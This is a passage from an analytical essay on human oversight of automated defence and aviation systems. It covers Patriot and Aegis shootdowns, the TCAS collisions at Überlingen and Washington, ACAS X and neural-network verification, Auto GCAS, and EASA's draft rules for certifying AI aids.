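Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied the shootings for the Army. He argues that success in 1991 made the Army complacent. It came to rely on the automatic mode while using less experienced crews and training them less. The remaining training emphasised drills over judgement.

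Automatic operation also left crews monitoring a system that was usually right, a job that people do badly even when well prepared. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever formal authority the crew has.

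He had made much the same argument in a 1992 working paper, which the laboratory published after the war as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), *The Human Side of Automation*. His argument was therefore not hindsight, although a general warning about supervision would fit many possible accidents. The British board and the Defense Science Board also support him on training. Both found that the Army had taught crews to trust the system. Army officials said in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

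Failed identification equipment is the strongest rival explanation for the Tornado shootdown. Central Command blamed the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and the British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But failed identification equipment cannot explain the F/A-18 shootdown if the original track was false, because no aircraft was at that position to reply.

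The software contributed to both losses by showing a missile where there was none. In the Tornado's case it was working as programmed, so the fault lay in its criteria for identifying missiles. The physicist Theodore Postol pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that, with Iraq's air force grounded, crews had no reason to fire at any aeroplane. A rule against firing at aeroplanes would have saved neither aircraft, because the system had labelled both tracks as missiles.

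Poor networking left the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado without information that might have stopped them from firing. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command centre were in contact, and their reports reinforced the same error. Agreement between several Patriot radars is weak confirmation if interference affects them all. A link to a different kind of sensor, such as a radar aircraft, would have been more useful, but the Defense Science Board found that the connections needed to combine such data were largely missing.

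Hawley's argument fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. A Tornado crew that had practised recognising false alarms might well have waited during the minute it had. In the F/A-18 case, the officer was trying to keep control of the launch, but the order had a different effect in automatic mode. Better training might have prevented this, but so would a system that required a separate command to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports a finding that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's claim that crews did as they had been trained to do. Central Command did not disclose which ones.

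Some crews could still doubt the system despite their training. The southern battery held its fire. The day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews need more expertise, but doubts that even good training can make people reliable supervisors of a system like Patriot. He still thinks a mass missile attack would require automatic operation, because human approval would be too slow. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to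 ask permission. The Army later changed the engagement process and added similar incidents to its training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests.

### The Navy's Aegis system and Iran Air 655

The US Navy's Aegis system can also identify threats and launch missiles automatically, under rules that its operators select, and it did not use machine learning either. CSET contrasts the Army's bias towards its automated system with the Navy's bias towards human decisions. Several sailors on an Aegis ship help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if they had little time and received no correct reply. A friendly aircraft with a broken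 transponder would also fail to send a correct reply.

Human judgement had already failed on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the ship's recordings.

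The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civil and military traffic. An operator briefly saw an IFF reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because the equipment's range did not follow the airliner unless the operator adjusted it by hand. The crew labelled the track an F-14, and the airliner did not answer their radio warnings.

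The recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily, but a sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The sailor's own console would have shown the opposite. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. The captain was watching a large screen that could not display altitude in real time, and he had less than a minute to make the final decision. Medical specialists suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of one explanation misperceive evidence against it.

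The Department of Defense says that Aegis could not identify aircraft types, although CSET writes that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis supplied correct altitude data, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Apart from the stray IFF reply, overreliance on the machine does not explain the mistake. The head of Central Command thought that the last false altitude report might have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it had settled the decision. The chairman still recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

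There are too few incidents to tell which service's approach is safer, and ships and land batteries have different crews and missions. But Aegis crews can make the same mistake as the Patriot crews. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another F/A-18, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

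The ship's IFF and data link had been unreliable, and the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The *Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group. Navy investigators nevertheless judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF software problem that also affected other ships.

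## Collision avoidance: systems that instruct the pilot and systems that take over

Airliners and fighters both carry software to prevent imminent crashes, but they divide the work between pilot and software differently. On an airliner, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works out how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. If the pilot does nothing, the airliner stays on its path. On an F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls the aircraft away from the ground if the pilot does not. Both systems use rules written by engineers, not machine learning.

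### How TCAS separates two aircraft

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude. It bases its alerts on time to closest approach rather than distance, because a fast jet ten miles away may arrive sooner than a light aircraft at five. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the crew typically hears "Traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. This traffic advisory tells them to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, giving an instruction such as "Climb, climb" and a target vertical speed.

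When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages over a data link so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. TCAS normally selects directions that keep the flight paths from crossing, so the higher aircraft usually climbs. If both units choose at the same moment and their choices clash, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

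The design assumes that a pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. With 25 seconds to go, the aircraft moves about 460 feet. If both crews comply, their aircraft end up about 920 feet further apart, but the two movements cancel out if one crew goes the wrong way.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened.

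One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
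|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic advisory | TCAS traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS instructs a climb | TCAS instructs a descent, and the captain complies |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb instruction; captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS instructs a faster descent |
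| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs a faster climb | |

All 71 people died. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved, and turned to an Airbus on the other screen. He did not know that TCAS had issued any instructions.

The Tupolev crew had reasons to believe the controller, who gave his instruction before TCAS did, repeated it, and appeared to know about the other aircraft. The BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not already told them to descend. The Tupolev crew failed to consider that the Boeing's crew had probably received a TCAS instruction to descend. Even staying level would probably have saved them, since a normal TCAS descent would have put the Boeing roughly 700 feet below them by the time the paths crossed.

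The rules gave the Tupolev crew poor guidance. Their flight manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also ranked air traffic control above TCAS for avoiding collisions. Rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, left pilots free to use their best judgement. The crew had trained on TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator.

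TCAS also had a weakness. It could reverse its instructions if one crew disobeyed, but only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same height, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Version 7.1 detects this situation, but Europe did not require it on all airliners until December 2015. EUROCONTROL counts eight similar encounters over Europe in the five years after the accident.

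There had also been a warning 17 months earlier, in January 2001, when a Japanese controller told the crew of a Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS instructed them to climb. They followed the controller, while the crew of a DC-10 followed their TCAS instruction to descend. Abrupt last-moment manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people aboard the 747.

The BFU asked ICAO to make the rule unambiguous, and it now is. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings still take priority over it. Once the crew reports "TCAS RA", the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. The controller may not know about the advisory until that call, although in some countries it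 now appears automatically on the controller's screen.

### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined radar recordings of more than nine million flight hours over western and central Europe and assessed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Their summary of the work, *What's Going On Up There?*, classified only 38% of these advisories as followed. Pilots ignored or flew opposite to 58%.

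The 38% figure is too harsh because it comes from a check eight seconds after the advisory. A level aircraft whose pilot waits the permitted five seconds needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required vertical speed, so a pilot who performs exactly to the standard narrowly fails the check. The researchers recognised this and checked again at 12 seconds, but almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly. Results were worse for climb and descend instructions, where FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30% and opposite reactions reached 22%.

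Other studies measured compliance differently. An earlier EUROCONTROL study, reported by Fortune (2015), found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up instructions. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of each advisory's duration, so some failures were brief lapses. Radar cannot show why a pilot did not comply, but manoeuvring opposite to the advisory is dangerous whatever the reason.

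Pilots get little practice with real advisories. The radar study recorded 1,256 initial advisories, about one for every 7,200 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 750 hours a year would see one about every ten years, which is too seldom to learn from experience how reliable TCAS is.

Many of the advisories also seem unnecessary. When an aircraft is climbing quickly and about to level off 1,000 feet below another, TCAS has no data on the planned level-off, so it projects the climb onwards and may instruct both crews to act. EUROCONTROL notes that most advisories occur within 2,000 feet of a planned level-off, and that in over two-thirds of European cases the aircraft have not yet breached the controllers' separation limits. Pilots call these nuisance alerts, but only later analysis can reliably show which advisories were unnecessary. Some pilots ignore an advisory because they think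 they can see the other aircraft, although they may be looking at the wrong one.

*TCAS RA not followed*, by Blajev and Drozdowski, gives an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about fivefold even with such patchy compliance, and would cut it further if pilots complied better.

One remedy is to have the autopilot follow the instruction, as it can on some Airbus aircraft, though this isn't guaranteed to help. When Pritchett and Fleming tested automatic responses, full compliance rose, but the share of time in compliance fell sharply for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude.

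### ACAS X and the cost of an alert

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a successor, ACAS X, since 2009. TCAS engineers wrote the alerting rules by hand. For ACAS X, they specify how aircraft behave and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the best advice in advance. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

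- States: everything the system needs to know about the encounter at one moment. For vertical advice, this means the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally, and any advisory already in force.
- Actions: the available advice, such as no alert, climb, descend or climb faster.
- Transition probabilities: for each state and action, how likely each possible next state is. These allow for slow pilots and for unexpected turns, climbs and descents by the other aircraft.
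- Costs: a very large penalty for a near collision, and smaller ones for issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing it.

Dynamic programming finds the best action by starting at the end of the encounter and working backwards. Write *J*ₖ(*s*) for the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* steps left, *C* for the immediate cost of an action, and *T* for the probability that it leads to a next state *s′*. Then:

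**Jₖ(s) = the minimum, over all actions a, of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Jₖ₋₁(s′)]**

With no steps left, the cost is the collision penalty if the aircraft have collided and zero otherwise. The computer uses those values to solve every state with one step left, then every state with two, and so on. It stores the results in a table, which the onboard system checks about once a second. Because sensors are imperfect, the system weighs the entries for several possible states.

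Suppose another aircraft is climbing towards yours, with a 90% chance of levelling off safely and a 10% chance of continuing to climb. An alert now would leave a collision risk of 0.05%. In ten seconds the system will be able to detect whether the other aircraft has levelled off. If it is still climbing then, the collision risk is 20% without an alert and 1% with one. Suppose also that the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 10 to an alert.

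The calculation starts with the later decision. If the other aircraft has levelled off, the best choice is no alert, which carries no penalty. If it is still climbing, the best choice is an alert, which has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20, compared with 200 for staying silent. The probability that it will still be climbing is 0.1, so the expected penalty for waiting is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The expected penalty for alerting now is 10 + 0.0005 × 1,000 = 10.5, which is higher, so the table's entry for the earlier state is "no alert".

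| Policy over 10,000 such encounters | Alerts | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 200 |
| Wait, then alert if the other aircraft is still climbing | 1,000 | 10 |
| Alert at once | 10,000 | 5 |
| Alert at once, but pilots ignore half of the alerts | 10,000 | About 103 |

If alerts had no downside, the best policy would be to alert at once. It would prevent five more collisions than the patient policy, but 9,000 of its 10,000 alerts would concern aircraft that were about to level off anyway. If this led pilots to ignore half of the alerts, there would be ten times as many collisions as under the patient policy. So even a designer who cares only about collisions has to limit nuisance alerts. Unnecessary manoeuvres can also bring an aircraft into conflict with a third one.

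The best policy also depends on how quickly pilots react. If slow responses left a 15% risk after a late alert, the expected penalty for waiting would be 0.1 × (10 + 150) = 16, and the system should alert at once.

Dynamic programming finds the best advice for the costs and probabilities it is given, but it cannot test whether those inputs are right. Designers choose the costs partly by simulating many encounters and adjusting the costs until both safety and the number of alerts look acceptable. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, simulations indicate that there would be about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions with ACAS Xa, the airliner version, than with the current TCAS, and fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* accepts ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS, but in April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first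 equipped aircraft would fly in Europe.

### Neural networks for drones

Researchers have used machine learning to shrink an ACAS X table, though the tables themselves are not machine learning. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns, so it has to consider bearing, heading and speed. Each added variable multiplies the number of states in the table. An early table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, and a set of 45 networks needed less than three megabytes.

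A network gives advice for every combination of inputs, including those between the table's entries, and nobody can test them all. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a statement holds for every input in a chosen range.

Each of these networks has 300 simple units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Fixing which units output zero reduces the network to linear equations, which are easy to check, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex fixes a unit only when necessary, so it avoids examining most of these combinations. It searches for an input that breaks the desired rule, and if none exists, the rule is proved.

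Under one such rule, a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks satisfy this rule. For some other rules, the solver found violations or ran out of time.

These proofs cover one advisory at a time, so they do not show that a drone following a series of advisories will avoid a collision. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) calculated every way an encounter could unfold. They proved simplified networks safe provided the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits, but unsafe encounters became possible when those limits were loosened. One way to restore the guarantee was to lower the penalty for alerting, so a stronger proof may mean more nuisance alerts.

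In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found encounters that ended in collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flew straight. The networks were an early research prototype, so the result doesn't show that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe. But it does mean that a certifier should ask for proofs about whole encounters, and even those would depend on assumptions about sensors and aircraft that only testing can check.

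### Auto GCAS takes control at the last moment

Pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become disoriented or fixated on a target, cannot follow an instruction. The US Air Force therefore began fitting its F-16s in 2014 with Auto GCAS, which Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA had developed.

An automatic ground-collision avoidance system continually predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five *g*, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes control only when almost no time remains to avoid the ground, then flies the manoeuvre and gives control back. The pilot can override it.

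The developers of Auto GCAS set three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS waits until a conscious, alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already.

A system that takes over can wait because it doesn't have to allow five seconds for a pilot to react. In the hypothetical encounter above, the policy of waiting worked only because the late manoeuvre was effective. Giving the machine control can therefore reduce nuisance activations as well as reaction time. But a late escape leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

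In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a high-*g* turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor shouted at the student to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. By 2019, the system's developers credited it with saving eight pilots and seven F-16s. That count depends on a judgement that the pilots would not have recovered alone. The judgement is easy to accept for an unconscious pilot but less certain for one who was already starting to pull up.

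*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho et al., 2016) found that test pilots' trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) depended on whether it avoided nuisance activations, whether its escape manoeuvre resembled the one they would choose, and whether they had seen evidence of its reliability. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons et al., 2016), a survey of 142 operational pilots, also found that trust had several sources, including experience with the system. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho et al., 2017), based on interviews with F-16 pilots, found that most accepted the system, helped by reports that it had saved pilots.

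These studies measure attitudes. Reliance on Auto GCAS is unusual because the pilot only has to leave it on. Overreliance would mean flying lower or less carefully because the system is there. In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did but scored higher on a complacency questionnaire, which gives some reason to worry about overreliance. The study did not measure whether the novices flew differently.

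Airliners could not simply copy Auto GCAS, which is designed to avoid the ground. A late escape from another aircraft may fail if its pilot turns or climbs unexpectedly. Fighter pilots are also strapped in and trained for five *g*, whereas much gentler manoeuvres injured people in the cabin of the Japanese 747.

### Too low for TCAS: the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided about 300 feet above the Potomac River near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), the jet was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south when the controller asked its crew to switch runways. The helicopter was following the river at low altitude.

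The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* explains that the jet's TCAS worked as designed, but altitude limits prevented it from issuing a resolution advisory. According to the BFU, the TCAS involved at Überlingen could not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. An instruction to descend would be dangerous so close to the ground. Aircraft also pass close to one another near airports, and EUROCONTROL says prototypes from the 1960s and 1970s would have produced too many false alarms there for crews to keep believing them. In 1992, TCAS designers raised the minimum altitude for advisories to make the system fit better with air traffic control.

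The other safeguards depended on people. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* reports that a blocked radio transmission kept the helicopter crew from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The crew were wearing night-vision goggles and believed they had the jet in sight. They were also flying above the route's permitted altitude, in a helicopter without integrated traffic alerts.

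The final report concludes that ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, could have significantly reduced the risk. The benefit of ACAS Xa depends heavily on its altitude limits, because its better advice can't help pilots at altitudes where the system withholds it. The NTSB has criticised a bill in Congress that would only require the FAA to study whether lowering the limits is feasible.

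ACAS Xr would advise the helicopter's crew, so it could help without any change to the airliner. In simulations described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a developmental version on the helicopter cut the risk of a near collision by more than half. In service, the benefit would also depend on whether crews followed its advice.

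## Europe's proposed rules for certifying AI aids in aviation

Aviation regulators normally approve flight software by checking that engineers wrote down everything it must do and can trace each piece of code to one of those requirements. A neural network does not fit this method because its developers supply examples instead of rules. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first draft of rules on the evidence AI systems need. EASA wrote the draft in response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems.

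The proposal builds on EASA's concept papers, a series of guidance documents that began in 2021. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying this guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the existing rules do not cover.

### Six levels of authority

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority the human keeps. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the six levels. The hypothetical examples below all concern a flight whose destination has just closed because of a storm.

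| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assists the human | Software shows the weather and runway length at nearby airports |
| 1B | Assists the human in making a decision | It ranks the airports and recommends one, and the crew choose |
| 2A | Cooperates with the human | The crew choose an airport, and the software selects a route and programs it, as agreed beforehand |
| 2B | Collaborates with the human | Software and crew work out the diversion together and swap tasks as things change |
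| 3A | Decides and acts, but a human can override it | An uncrewed freighter diverts by itself, and a supervisor on the ground can stop it |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and no human can override it | The freighter diverts by itself, and nobody can stop it |

The largest step for the operator is from 1B to 2A. At Level 1, nothing happens until a person acts on the advice. At Level 2, systems take decisions automatically under human oversight, according to EASA's (2024) announcement of the second concept paper. The term "cooperation" understates this change, because the human's role can shift from making decisions to supervising them.

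In EASA's 2024 concept paper, a cooperating system (2A) helps people reach their own goal, keeps to a division of tasks fixed in advance, and reports what it has done. A collaborating system (2B) works with the human on a shared goal, so both need shared awareness of the situation, and they can reassign tasks as they go. In the storm example, a 2B system might warn that the chosen runway is too short when wet, then take over the radio while the captain deals with a sick passenger.

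Only 2B would meet the strict research definition of a team, though EASA uses "human-AI teaming" for both. 2B also adds a way to fail, because crew members who can hand tasks back and forth with the AI must keep track of who is doing what. The Patriot officer's order to bring launchers to ready is an example of what can happen when someone loses track of a machine's mode.

EASA's AI levels describe how much authority a system has, rather than how much harm it could do. A 1A display that leaves out another aircraft could do more harm than a 2A system that changes radio frequencies. EASA therefore uses a second scale, the design assurance level, which runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA will at first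 accept machine learning only at level C or below. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which will have to follow the rules.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA substitutes learning assurance for tracing code to requirements. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, including on new inputs. Ordinary aircraft development follows a V-shaped process in which engineers break requirements down until they reach code, then test their way back up. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, so the combined process is W-shaped.

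One example of an AI aid is a camera system that spots other aircraft and marks them for the pilot. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes visual traffic detection among the uses developers are working on.

The developer starts by defining the operational design domain, the conditions under which the model must work. For the camera, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, and backgrounds of sky, sea, forest or city. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* explains that this definition also guides the choice of data. For example, a developer who leaves out low sun has no reason to collect pictures taken facing it.

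The next requirements are that the data be complete, accurate and correctly labelled. Completeness is hard to achieve. Six conditions with five settings each give 15,625 combinations, so a million pictures would average only 64 per combination. Pictures from real flights would cover the common combinations many times over and miss some of the rare ones.

Labelling errors affect both training and testing. If the person labelling the training images misses a distant glider, the model learns to ignore gliders. If the same mistake occurs in the test set, a correct detection of the glider counts as a false alarm.

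EASA also wants the training and test data to be independent. If a developer splits alternate frames of one video between the two sets, the model will score well on the test because it was trained on nearly identical images.

The developer trains the model on the ground and freezes it before installation. EASA does not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Its guidance focuses on supervised learning, in which every training example is labeled with the right answer. The developer must record the whole process, from raw data to finished model, so that an auditor can trace which data and settings produced a given version.

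Engineers then verify the trained model by measuring its performance on independent data, checking whether small changes such as image noise disrupt its output, and setting a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse it could perform in service than in the test. Such a bound normally assumes that conditions in service resemble those in the test data, so it depends on the operational design domain.

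The model installed on an aircraft often differs slightly from the one engineers trained. They may have to shrink the trained model for the aircraft's computer, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer digits, and must show that this has not made it worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to check the model as part of the larger system, because testing pieces of software and hardware separately is not enough. If the developer later changes the computer, someone must work out which parts of the evidence to redo.

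After approval, the operator or manufacturer monitors the system. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records for investigators. They can update the system only through controlled, documented changes. The camera system cannot log an aircraft it never detected, so a useful monitoring programme would compare its detections with another source, such as transponder data.

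### Why testing alone cannot suffice

Testing the finished system until its failure rate is known cannot replace most of this for the most critical functions, because it would take too long.

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). After *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

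**e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n**

Testers therefore need about three billion failure-free hours to show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The table applies the same rule to the customary safety targets for large airliners, using a test fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Worst effect of a failure | Design assurance level | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the test fleet |
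|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4 days |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

EASA's initial limit falls between C and B, which is also about where this kind of testing stops being practical. Bezzecchi and colleagues give a more general reason for the limit, the shortage of operational experience and accepted assurance techniques.

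A data centre that simulated a million flight hours every hour would finish the last row in about four months. But those hours would include only the kinds of weather, sensor fault and odd behaviour that somebody had built into the simulator, so they would provide little evidence about any others.

Retraining a model may fix one error and introduce another elsewhere, so on a strict view the count of failure-free hours starts again. Patching ordinary software causes the same problem, but engineers can usually work out which functions a patch affects.

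Test pictures run into the same rule. If the camera system makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent pictures, its error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A system that analyses one picture a second would then make about one mistake an hour. (In practice the mistakes would probably come in runs, because successive pictures look alike.)

Nobody tests ordinary flight software for three billion hours either. Regulators accept it partly because engineers can show that their tests have exercised all of the code. This check, called structural coverage, is useful because an unexecuted branch may hide a fault. But every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage, so testers can't use coverage to judge how thorough their tests are.

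Mathematical proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks need an exact rule, stated for instance in distances and angles. No one has an exact definition of what an aircraft looks like in a few hundred pixels, so a regulator has to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence for perception systems. Learning assurance is mostly a method for collecting that evidence.

### Can the operator's check count as evidence?

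If neither tests nor proofs can show that the software is reliable enough, a developer may argue that the operator will catch its mistakes. Suppose an aid makes one error per 1,000 hours and the operator catches nine errors in ten. Only one error per 10,000 hours then goes uncaught, a tenfold improvement without further work by the developer.

The multiplication is valid only if the operator catches nine in ten of the errors that the aid really makes. Write *e* for the aid's errors per hour, *c* for the share of them that come from faulty data which the operator sees too, and *d* for the share of the other errors that the operator catches. If nobody can catch the shared errors, then:

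**uncaught errors per hour = e × [c + (1 − c) × (1 − d)]**

With no shared errors, there is one uncaught error in 10,000 hours, as before. If a fifth of the errors are shared, there is one in about 3,600 hours, and if half are, one in about 1,800. Better operators can't fix this, because with a fifth of the errors shared, even a person who caught all the others would leave one uncaught error in 5,000 hours. Only a separate source of information, such as a second sensor or a view out of the window, can improve on that.

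The nine-in-ten catch rate is doubtful. If operators caught only about a third of the errors, as Skitka's students did when given wrong instructions, one error would get through about every 1,540 hours. Trained crews may well do better, although the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator did no better.

A developer could measure the catch rate, but not easily. To show with 95% confidence that operators catch at least 90% of errors, the developer would have to see them catch 29 out of 29. At one error per 1,000 hours, that would take about 29,000 hours. Planting errors in a simulator would be quicker, but would probably overstate the catch rate.

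EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It proposes that an AI tool aviation organisations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check. Regulators would do well to apply the same distinction in cockpits and control rooms.

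### Explanations and human factors at Level 2

EASA also aims to make the human check more effective. Its guidance requires developers to provide two kinds of explanation. Development explainability helps engineers and auditors understand the model's behaviour. Operational explainability gives pilots and controllers understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the system reached its result, with suitable detail and at the right time.

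For the storm diversion, this might mean telling the crew that the system ruled out the nearest airport because of crosswind, and how old the wind report is. The crew would need this before the aircraft turned, since a full technical account ten minutes later would help only an investigator.

The 2024 concept paper sets more specific objectives. EASA wants the system to indicate how reliable its output is, to give more detail on request, and to check whether its inputs are still inside the operational design domain. For Level 2, the human-factors objectives include these:

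- If procedures require a person to validate a decision, the system must be able to ask for that cross-check.
- In a complex but normal situation, it should recognise a poor plan, argue for a better one, and cope with having its proposal rejected.
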